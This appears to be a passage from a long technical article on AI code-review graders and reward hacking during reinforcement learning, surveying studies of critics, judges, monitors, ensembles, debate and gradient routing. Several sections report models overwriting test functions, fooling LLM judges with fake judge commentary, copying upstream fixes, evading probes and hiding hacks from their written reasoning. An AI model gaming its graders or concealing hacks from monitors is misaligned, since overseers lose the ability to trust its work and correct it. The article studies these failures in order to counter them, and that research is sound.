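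| Reactions | "Clean retry logic, and a very clear docstring" | A warning about the double charge that the author at first thinks is wrong |
| Code change | "Rename `attempt` to `attempt_number`" | A warning about the double charge that the author accepts but deals with in a later pull request |
| Match with a past comment | "Why three attempts?", which the original reviewer also asked | A warning about the double charge, which the original reviewer missed |

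### CriticGPT and the preferences of raters

The best-known early reviewer trained on raters' preferences is OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that helped people check ChatGPT's answers. It received a question and ChatGPT's answer, and wrote a critique made up of comments on quoted passages (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

Raters struggle to tell whether a comment on unfamiliar code is true, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs hard to catch, the contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

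The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks (complaints too small to be useful), and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and the critic was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on that reward model.

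Raters agreed more often when they knew what the bug was. They agreed less on unmodified code, and training on those ratings produced worse critics. But knowing the bug only helps a rater check whether a critique found it. If the critique also reports three other problems, the rater must judge them without help.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's two accounts differ on what those critiques were compared with. The paper's abstract says critiques by people. OpenAI's public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says critiques by ChatGPT, and attributes the preference partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

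Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues added a search that sampled 28 critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

$$ \text{reward model's score} + c \times \text{number of quoted passages} $$

Suppose one critique comments on two passages and has a reward of 1.5, while another comments on six and has a reward of 1.0. With c = 0.1 per passage, the totals are 1.7 and 1.6, so the search keeps the short critique. With c = 0.2, they are 1.9 and 2.2, so it keeps the long one. Raising c therefore favors longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. The right value of c depends on how much each kind of error harms the people who use the critiques, so the reward model can't determine it.

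People who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. However, OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. A reviewing model's errors can therefore enter the human judgements used to train later graders.

### CoRAL and the imitation of past reviews

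Getting a score from old code reviews takes much less work, because nobody has to rate anything. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) uses 176,616 examples from GitHub, each containing the submitted code, a reviewer's comment and the author's revision. Its system, CoRAL, uses one of two rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write review comments.

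The first reward measures how similar the generated comment is to the human reviewer's. A language model converts each comment into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. "Move the declaration outside the loop" can earn a high reward even if the human reviewer worded the request differently.

The second reward tests whether the comment is useful to another model, which receives the code and the comment and edits the code accordingly. In the most successful version, the reward is the similarity between this edit and the code author's actual revision. The similarity metric, CrystalBLEU, counts shared sequences of code but ignores very common ones. A vague comment such as "this is unnecessarily complex" should earn less than one that describes the change needed.

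Training with the first reward raised the average similarity of comments from 0.18 to 0.29, and training with the second raised the average similarity of edits from 0.77 to 0.84. The edits probably started so high because a revision usually keeps most of the original code. OpenAI's o3-mini, acting as a judge, picked comments from the model trained with the second reward in 70% of pairs and comments from the same model without reinforcement learning in 25%. In a check of 100 pairs, a person agreed with o3-mini 76% of the time.

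The second reward is closer to what a review is for, but it still uses the recorded revision as the right answer. If the original reviewer missed the double charge, the author's revision doesn't fix it. A comment that explains the problem would lead the second model to make a different edit, so the comment would probably earn a lower reward. The reward also doesn't involve running the code, so it can't distinguish a revision that fixed a bug from one that introduced one.

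### How well automated scores of comments match people

Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues also compared their models by BLEU, an older measure of how many word sequences a generated comment shares with the human one. The median score rose from 7.05 to 8.67 out of 100 with the second reward. Such a gain is weak evidence about whether the comments found real problems.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested this while building MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 review tasks from merged pull requests that went through at least two rounds of review. For a tenth of the comments that language models had written for the benchmark, four experienced developers recorded whether the comments identified the known defects. The researchers then measured how well automated scores agreed with the developers' judgments, using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives larger disagreements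 more weight.

| Automated score | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 (word overlap) | 0.27 |
| LLM judge rates the comment's overall quality | 0.55–0.60 |
| LLM judge checks whether the comment identifies the known defect | 0.67–0.73 |

The ranges cover three judge models. As with judges of code, agreement was highest when the judge had a specific question to answer. But asking such a question requires a list of known defects, and this list contains only problems that human reviewers raised, so a comment about a serious bug they all missed would count as a false alarm.

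However, many false alarms in MCR-Bench were genuine mistakes by the models. When programmers classified them, 32.5% concerned defects the author had already fixed, and 27.8% came from "over-reviewing", in which a model presented speculation or an optional improvement as a defect.

A judge can also score how well a comment is written without determining whether it is correct. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B rate nearly all the comments in the collection CoRAL used for relevance, clarity and conciseness on a scale of 1 to 10. They compared its ratings with their own on 100 comments and with those of two other models on 1,668.

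| Criterion | Llama and the researchers (Cohen's kappa) | Llama and GPT-5-nano (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Clarity | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Conciseness | 0.76 | 0.34 |

The two columns use different statistics, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the second column suggests that a comment's score depends a good deal on which model gives it. If the selection of the 1,668 comments removed most of the bad ones, it would have lowered these correlations.

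The researchers then removed the least relevant 3% of comments and asked Llama to reword the rest without changing their message. Llama's average clarity rating rose from 7.7 to 9.0. (The paper gives the starting figure as 6.89, but that figure and the one for conciseness seem to be swapped, since civil comments, which made up 99% of the total, averaged 7.75 for clarity.) A reviewing model rewarded for clarity could therefore gain more than a point without finding anything new in the code.

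Rewording also sometimes changed the message. The share of comments that told the author what to do rose from 63% to 90%. One reviewer had asked, with some swearing, whether the code should use −1 or 0 for an invalid ID. The reworded comment was clearer and more polite, but it recommended 0, and the reviewer had never said which was right.

### Meta's reviewer and the price of precision

A reviewer's *precision* is the share of its comments that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of the real problems that it finds. Posting only the comments most likely to be correct raises precision and lowers recall.

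*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case at Meta. The system looks for maintainability problems, such as duplicated logic, and had reached more than 5,000 engineers. One fine-tuned Llama model, the collector, lists possible issues in a change. A second, the validator, scores each issue from 0 to 10. Developers see only the issues that score above a threshold and pass a set of handwritten rules.

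The validator learned from the feedback of developers who had tried an early version on about 1,500 changes, clicking thumbs up or down and explaining why. On 200 new examples, split evenly between the two reactions, it predicted the reaction correctly 62% of the time. The same model got 56% right before this training, and guessing would get 50%. Although the validator was rather weak, its scores also determined which issues the collector was trained to prefer, so its errors affected both what the system looked for and what it showed.

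| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Collector alone | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| Collector, validator and rules | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles, with rules | 51.6% | 11.5% |

The published figures imply that the test set contained about 190 known issues. At a recall of 1.2%, the full system found two or three of them per run, so its precision of 78% is based on very few comments. Wong and colleagues chose high precision over recall because developers wanted the reported issues to be valid and didn't mind if the system missed others.

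The models' low precision on their own may be partly due to the test's design. The test counted an issue as known only if GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro had found it and at least two engineers had confirmed it. A real problem that all three models had missed therefore counted as a false alarm, which also favours Claude in the comparison.

When the system was in use, about 60% of developers' reactions each week were positive. Wong and colleagues saw this share rise when precision on the test set rose, though not in proportion. A fall in recall would not show up in this share, because developers can't react to comments the system never posted.

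### What OpenAI measures about its Codex reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also review code. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explained how OpenAI decides which comments are worth posting. A comment should have a positive expected value:

$$ pS - V - (1-p)F $$

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct, S the harm that a correct comment prevents, V the effort of checking it, and F the damage from a false alarm. Suppose that checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. Here are three invented comments:

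| Comment | Chance of being correct | Minutes saved if correct | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash on empty input | 60% | 60 | 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 |
| A typo in a code comment | 95% | 5 | 4.75 − 10 − 1 = −6.25 |
| A customer charged twice | 10% | 3,000 | 300 − 10 − 18 = 272 |

Under the formula, the first and third comments are worth posting and the second is not. A reviewer selected purely for precision would keep the comment about the typo and drop the one about the double charge. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar point about style, noting that a correct comment can have negative value. But a reviewer rarely knows how much harm a bug would do, and OpenAI describes its balance as an "opinionated guess".

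OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall to get higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms. Users can shift this balance with written instructions, such as to report only the most certain and critical faults or to share as many findings as possible. OpenAI also trained the model specifically for review and let it read the whole codebase and run code. In human evaluations on recent open-source changes, the trained reviewer made fewer wrong or unimportant comments than GPT-5 given only the changed lines.

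Even experienced engineers find such evaluations difficult when the code isn't theirs. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even on her own code, she at first dismissed comments from Codex and took an hour to find out that it was right. A quick thumbs-down would have recorded a correct comment as a bad one.

OpenAI therefore also relies on usage data. Developers address 52.7% of the reviewer's comments with a code change, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive. Both figures suggest developers find the reviewer useful, but neither measures how much the code improves.

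A code change made in response to a review comment may be trivial or wrong. Authors often make the change with Codex's help, so Codex may be writing both the comment and the change. A comment that the author ignores may still be right. The reactions come only from people who chose to click, and OpenAI doesn't report how many did. If 1,000 comments drew 50 reactions and 40 were positive, the positive share would be 80%.

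Both figures can also improve while the reviewer becomes less useful. Suppose authors act on 53 of 100 comments, including ten of the reviewer's 40 lowest-confidence comments. If the reviewer drops those 40, the share they act on rises from 53% to 72% (43 of 60), but the authors lose ten comments they would have used.

OpenAI has also seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes. This measure is closer to actual code quality, but OpenAI gives no numbers, and other changes at the company could have contributed to the drop.

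### Following authors' responses across GitHub

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer et al., 2026) measured how authors responded to automated reviewers in more than 500,000 public pull requests. A language model listed the reviewer's suggestions and the problems the author later addressed, then matched the two lists. In March and April 2026, 66.1% of Codex's suggestions matched a later change. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, because the benchmark leaves out the more than half of pull requests in which no person commented or changed the code after the review.

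To check the measure, experts judged 150 comments without seeing how the author had responded, and found that 60.7% identified a real issue. Across 11 tools, the experts' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the share of suggestions that matched a change. Authors' responses help show which tools are better, but the correlation is imprecise with only 11 tools and is much weaker evidence about any single comment. A match also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks.

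Developers sometimes act on incorrect review comments. One developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described AI comments that made no sense but looked plausible, so people changed their code and introduced problems. Scoring comments by whether they lead to code changes would count these as successes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reviewing model could learn from authors' responses. They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer suggestions that authors had acted on, and another to prefer suggestions that authors had ignored. The first copy scored 6 to 9 points higher on F1, which combines precision and recall, so the responses contain something a model can learn. Reinforcement learning would need another grader to predict the responses, because authors respond long after the model writes its comment.

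### Why the training grader should not be the shipped reviewer

A model that finds faults in code could serve both as the grader that trains a coding model and as the reviewer that developers use. Trębacz and colleagues argue against using one model for both, because different errors are acceptable in each job.

During training, OpenAI wants the grader to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts more false alarms, since no person has to read them. The grader can also receive extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the code should do. A deployed reviewer often has to work from an incomplete specification, and it loses developers' trust if it objects to things they intended.

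The coding model may also learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it could start writing overly cautious or stylised code, which would make later review harder. False alarms in training are therefore harmless only if they are fairly random. If a grader always flags short functions without explicit checks, the coding model will learn to add unnecessary checks.

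Reusing the grader as the reviewer would also make the remaining bugs harder to find. Suppose a coding model would write 100 bugs, and training removes the 80 that its grader can detect. If the same grader then reviews the code, it finds none of the other 20. A reviewer that also detects 80% of bugs, but whose errors are unrelated to the grader's, would find 16 of them.

OpenAI's separation is only partial, because the Codex that writes code and the Codex that reviews it are the same underlying model with different tasks. The company watches for signs that the model is learning to evade its own review. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on those written by people. OpenAI considers these rates similar, but the difference could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at judging its own model's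 code, or that people put less effort into pull requests they didn't write.

In another test, OpenAI limited how much computation the reviewer could use and counted how many known issues it still found. Recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on human code. The test covered only issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it excludes bugs that both versions of the reviewer miss.

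### When acting on a review breaks working code

A true comment can still make code worse if whoever acts on it makes a mistake. The AI company Imbue tested this with three agents on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote a patch, another reviewed it, and a third revised the patch in response. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse*, published in April 2026, reports no statistically significant change in the average test score. The score stayed the same in more than 70% of trials.

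Some of the reviews clearly helped. One patch for the automation tool Ansible had passed 22 of 23 tests, and after the review all four versions of the fixer got it to pass the remaining test. Other revisions fixed faults that no test covered, such as start-up work that a program repeated on every call.

To look for harm, Imbue took 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them. Six of the eight issues were requests for more tests, and two were possible errors in the code. After the fixer responded, one of the 15 patches no longer passed. With so few patches, the true rate of such failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The experiment also couldn't show any benefit, because a patch that already passes every test can't score higher.

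In one failure Imbue describes, an agent running Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser read colour values, and the reviewer reasonably asked for tests of percentages and boundary values. The fixer, running the weaker Claude Sonnet, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and the fixer dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes. The browser was left with a new bug, but the comment would score well on most of the usual estimates because it was true and led to a code change.

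Longer explanations made such overreach more likely. Imbue gave fixers either a full review of more than 6,000 characters or a summary of fewer than 1,000.

| Fixer | Average lines changed, full review | Average lines changed, summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 46 | 19 |

In one task, the reviewer reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Sonnet fixed all three by changing four lines when it was given the summary, and the patch still passed 16 of 17 tests. With the full review, it changed 113 lines in eight files, and only eight tests passed. A rater who prefers thorough explanations would probably have chosen the full review.

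Imbue then softened the fixer's instructions, telling it to fix the issues only when confident. Every version of the softer instruction reduced Sonnet's overreach and prevented its worst failures, but had little effect on Opus. The reviewer's comments were no better than before, so a score based on their text alone would not have changed.

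## Ways to keep the score tied to quality

Most remedies for overoptimisation either limit the optimiser or make the grader harder to exploit. They rarely address flaws that reviewers overlook, because they are designed as if the reviewers' judgement were correct.

### Stopping early and limiting divergence

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before quality falls, without changing the grader. A developer can end training early, draw fewer samples in best-of-n, or limit the KL divergence. In the 2022 scaling-laws experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. Aouad and colleagues give a rule for how a KL limit should grow with the data, but it doesn't determine how large the limit should be.

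To stop training at the peak, a developer has to know which checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) is best, and Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can tell without correct labels. Reviewers can label a sample, but small samples are too noisy. If they judge 200 patches from each checkpoint and accept about half, each acceptance rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point decline, they would need to judge about 1,600 patches per checkpoint. Since the measured curves are fairly flat near their peaks, a developer who is unsure usually loses little by stopping too soon.

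A stopping point that suits one training run may not suit the next. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order, and hacking emerged earlier in some runs than in others. Every run included a KL penalty, but all ten runs without further safeguards ended in reward hacking. A much tighter penalty might have prevented this, but it would also have held back honest learning.

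### Cautious graders and the mistakes they share

A second remedy tries to narrow the grader gap by using several graders, called an ensemble, and distrusting scores on which they disagree. A cautious, or *pessimistic*, score is either the lowest score any member gives or

$$ G_{\text{cautious}} = \bar G - c\,s $$

where Ḡ is the members' average, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and c sets the degree of caution. The table applies both rules to four invented patches, with c = 1.

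| Patch | Actual quality | Scores from three graders | Average | Lowest | Average minus s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good patch | 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Bad patch that fools one grader | 4 | 10, 7, 5 | 7.3 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Better patch with an unfamiliar design | 9 | 5, 9, 9 | 7.7 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Bad patch that fools all three | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

The average ranks the patch that fools one grader above the ordinary one, and both cautious rules correct this. But they also mark down the best patch of the four, because graders tend to disagree about code unlike what they trained on. All three rules choose the last patch. If grader j's score is Q + b + e_j, where b is an error that all the graders share, then b cancels out of the standard deviation, so penalizing disagreement cannot reveal it, however large the penalty.

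*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of small reward models using the gold-model design from 2022. Combining their scores cautiously nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning it reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles mitigated the problem less completely on chat and summarisation. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because they had fewer mistakes in common, but policies still exploited the mistakes that every member made.

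Graders that learn from the same reviewers will miss the same problems those reviewers miss, such as the double charge in the payment example, so their scores will differ little on code with those problems.

Using judges from different developers may also help less than hoped. In three of their runs, Wong and colleagues penalised hacks that one LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, detected. By the end of training, that judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three judges from other developers had dropped by 30% to 34%, even though the policy had never trained against them. The policy had learned to do something that fooled judges in general, not only the one used in training. The margins of error are wide, with the smallest of the three drops ranging from 12% to 48%, and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have held up.

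### Updating the grader as the policy changes

A grader that was accurate on the starting policy's code may be wrong about what the policy writes later. Developers can collect new labels during training and retrain the grader on them. Labelling the winners can expose more of the grader's mistakes than labelling random outputs. With the blind-spot grader described earlier, only one random patch in 100 has the flaw, but at n = 64 nearly half of the winners do. A sample of 20 random patches would probably contain no flawed ones, while 20 winners would contain about nine. The new labels still come from reviewers, so retraining helps only with flaws that reviewers notice.

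*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, and describes a monitor that the team revised throughout training. The main reward came from tests, which check the finished patch but not how the agent produced it. An agent could therefore pass by finding the original pull request online and copying the fix. Before training with the monitor, the team reviewed an earlier version of the model. It had retrieved a ready-made solution in only 4% of its attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. Overfitting to the visible tests was much more common, at 30% of attempts, but only 52% of those passed. Training was therefore more likely to reinforce retrieving a solution, even though the model did this less often.

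The monitor keeps a list of suspicious patterns. Each entry describes what evidence to look for in the record of commands, network requests and edited files, what the agent could have learned that way, and how to respond. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the monitor reduces the attempt's reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or set off the monitor, and adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

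The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. These are the averages, and the last row is the sum of the two above it:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that set off the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Shortcut successes (passed the tests, set off the monitor) | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Clean successes (passed the tests, did not set it off) | 40.22% | 60.53% |
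| All attempts that passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, which passed almost eight points more often.

However, the monitor used to shape the training also determines which successes count as clean. A success that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as clean, and training rewarded the policy for finding such shortcuts. Regular updates to the list make this less likely, but another model searches for new shortcuts and may miss the same ones.

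The 20-point rise in clean successes may also overstate how many more tasks the monitored model can solve, because some attempts that used a shortcut might have succeeded without it. The monitored model solves about 20 points more of the tasks if every shortcut success in the first column depended on the shortcut, and about eight points fewer if none did. Reviewers could narrow this range by reading a sample of "clean" successes without knowing which model produced them, or by running both models with the shortcuts blocked.

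### Letting a critic argue against the answer

A weak judge may accept a flawed patch because it never examines the part that contains the flaw. Debate helps the judge by having a model as strong as the one being judged criticise the work. In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, a policy solved competition mathematics problems and a second copy of the same policy criticised each solution. A smaller judge model read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver and critic were each rewarded with their share of the votes, so six votes for the solution earned the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved the policy in both roles but left the judge unchanged.

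The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure what was happening. To track the judge they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$ \mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} $$

Here TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong ones it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. When most solutions are correct, it shows a judge's decline more clearly than accuracy does. For example, if 73 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge might at first accept 70 correct and 13 wrong ones, and later accept all 73 correct ones and 25 of the 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall only from 84% to 75%, but its MCC would fall from 0.56 to 0.23.

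Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily. By the time training was 30% complete, the policy was inserting text that posed as the judge's own commentary into about 90% of solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. For a developer without correct answers, the stability matters more than the two points because it makes the choice of when to stop training less important.

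The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials its critiques grew so long that it won almost every debate, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words, which cut off some explanations that might have helped. Asking the critic to be honest made no difference. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for agreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the critic often invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of this.

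Some simpler ideas failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than showing it one, so this may also be a risk when training on pairwise verdicts. A critic that was not trained alongside the solver helped no more than no critic at all. Kenton and colleagues also cite a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

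Nobody has shown that these results apply to code review. Debate is one of the few remedies that could reduce both the reviewer gap and the grader gap, because the critic is rewarded for finding flaws and does not have to learn from reviewers which flaws to look for. A judge that would never have thought of the double charge may be able to confirm it once a critic describes the lost reply from the bank. A claim that a design will be difficult to extend is much harder to confirm, and a judge might believe whichever side sounds more experienced.

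### Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects

When training models on their programming problems, Wong and colleagues subtracted points whenever a monitor detected a hack. The monitor was either an LLM judge that read the model's answer or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained against the judge finished slightly better at solving the problems than before training, and those trained against the probe finished slightly worse.

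The monitors failed because a policy could learn the pattern in their errors, not because they were too inaccurate. The researchers simulated monitors that gave wrong verdicts at random, 10% or 30% of the time. These did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

The rewards in the experiment show why. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if the tests passed. A hack earned all 3.5. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, so it earned 1.55 on average. If a flag costs 3 points and the monitor gives the right verdict with probability a, the expected rewards are

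$$ \text{hack: } 3.5 - 3a \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 1.55 - 3(1-a) $$

Wong and colleagues give rewards of 0.8 for a hack and 1.25 for an honest attempt when the monitor's accuracy, a, is 0.9. The two rewards are equal at a = 0.825. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy stays above that threshold throughout training. A real monitor may start above it, but if the policy finds a way of hacking that the monitor catches only 60% of the time, the hack earns 1.7, which is more than an honest attempt earns.

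Light or infrequent penalties did not deter hacking. Heavy penalties worked better but made the monitor's score the largest part of the reward. With the heaviest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's suspicion score, the model ended up writing only wrong answers in 40% of runs. When a probe flagged attempts, dropping them from training instead of penalising them stopped the model from changing its activations to evade the probe, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

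More capable judges and easier problems helped more. Four LLM judges looked about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. With easier problems, only six of ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often. In a second environment, the model wrote biographies and could score well by making up facts. A stronger judge with a lower threshold stopped this, while a simpler judge had no effect. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no intervention fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. They tested one small model, which did not reason before answering.

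### Learning the hack in a part that can be removed

A penalty for flagged hacks still leaves the policy rewarded for hacks that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged when the monitor flags an attempt, so the policy gains nothing by evading the monitor. GRAFT adds two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to a model. An ordinary attempt updates both adapters, while a flagged attempt updates only one, the "forget" adapter. After training, the developer deletes that adapter, which ideally removes the habit of hacking.

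In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by filling in a short Python program. It also returned the test for its own answer, so it could cheat in three ways, and the monitor recognised only one. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped cheating in that way but cheated in another on about 26% of puzzles. A developer with only this monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the rate of all cheating fell to almost zero once the forget adapter was removed. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The monitor's verdicts mattered, because a model with the same two adapters but no special treatment of flagged attempts still cheated about 22% of the time after one adapter was removed.

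The undetected kinds of cheating probably stayed rare in this experiment because the policy already earned full marks from the kind the monitor could detect. Other kinds offered no advantage, so training never reinforced them. This can't explain all the results, and the researchers have only limited evidence for the other mechanisms they propose.

A second experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate records of coding agents at work. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers had labelled only a fifth of those. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on records perfectly filtered to remove cheating did so on about 30%. Without that instruction, models trained with nearly every method cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, so those results were too close to distinguish the methods. The researchers did only one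 training run per method.

Deleting GRAFT's forget adapter may also delete useful skills that the model stored there, and the method often does somewhat worse on the intended task than a penalty does. If the policy comes to cheat on every attempt, it has no honest successes left to learn from. Undetected hacks will survive if they have too little in common with detected ones. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the same team, describes the evidence as limited to small models and simple monitors. None of the reinforcement learning experiments used an LLM judge as the monitor. The method may also be poorly suited to faults of code quality, because a monitor can detect whether a program tampered with its tests, but excessive comments and needless complexity are matters of degree.

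### When training acts on the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of hacking. Training that rewards or penalises the content of this reasoning can remove those signs without stopping the hacking. Google found an example in one of its own training runs, which had put direct pressure on the written reasoning.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related words became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In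 a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

A developer who uses an LLM judge to score patches should keep the coding model's private reasoning out of the judge's prompt, as Kenton and colleagues did. This may not be enough, because Wong and colleagues cite work suggesting that penalizing only the output can also make the reasoning less revealing.

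### An audit that does not depend on the grader

Even with these methods, a developer cannot tell from the grader's score whether the code got better. That requires a separate audit, which can be fairly small if the developer plans it before training.

The first check is a blind review of the patches that the grader scored highest, since its mistakes are concentrated there. Reviewers should see them mixed with human patches and patches from the starting model, without knowing which is which. The human patches provide a baseline for the acceptance rate, which is needed because the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged. If reviewers read 300 high-scoring patches and find no case of a particular flaw, it probably occurs in fewer than 1% of such patches, provided the reviewers would have noticed it.

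Planting known flaws in a few extra patches shows whether reviewers would catch real ones. If reviewers catch six of 20 planted flaws of one kind and find nine real ones among the 300 patches, the true number is probably closer to 30. This assumes that the real flaws are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. Braz and Aeberhard found that telling reviewers what to look for, such as security flaws, also raises their detection rate.

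The second part is a measure that the training never used, even indirectly. If the reward included one analyzer's warnings, a different analyzer that reports many of the same warnings does not qualify. Tests that attack the program would qualify, as would the time other programmers take to extend the code. The tasks should come from ordinary use where possible, because a policy that reasons about its grader may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Once developers use this measure to choose training settings, they are indirectly optimizing for it and need a new one.

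The third part is a baseline with equal compute. A trained model should beat the starting model given the same total compute, not just a single attempt by it. If training used as much compute as a million attempts, and the model will handle 100,000 tasks, the same compute would allow ten more attempts at every task, so the fair comparison is best-of-11 from the starting model.

This comparison needs its own random sample of tasks. The high-scoring patches are useful for finding the grader's mistakes, but choosing them by score makes the trained model look worse than it is. Here are invented results for 300 random tasks:

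| | Grader's average score | Blind reviewers accept | Pass reserved security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt | 5.2 | 38% | 71% |
| Starting model, best-of-11 | 6.9 | 52% | 70% |
| Trained model, one attempt | 7.8 | 50% | 58% |

The trained model has the highest score, and reviewers accept its patches much more often than single attempts by the starting model. But they like the best-of-11 patches just as well, and the trained model's code is less secure, which the reviewers apparently did not notice. A developer with these results should not use the trained model as it is.

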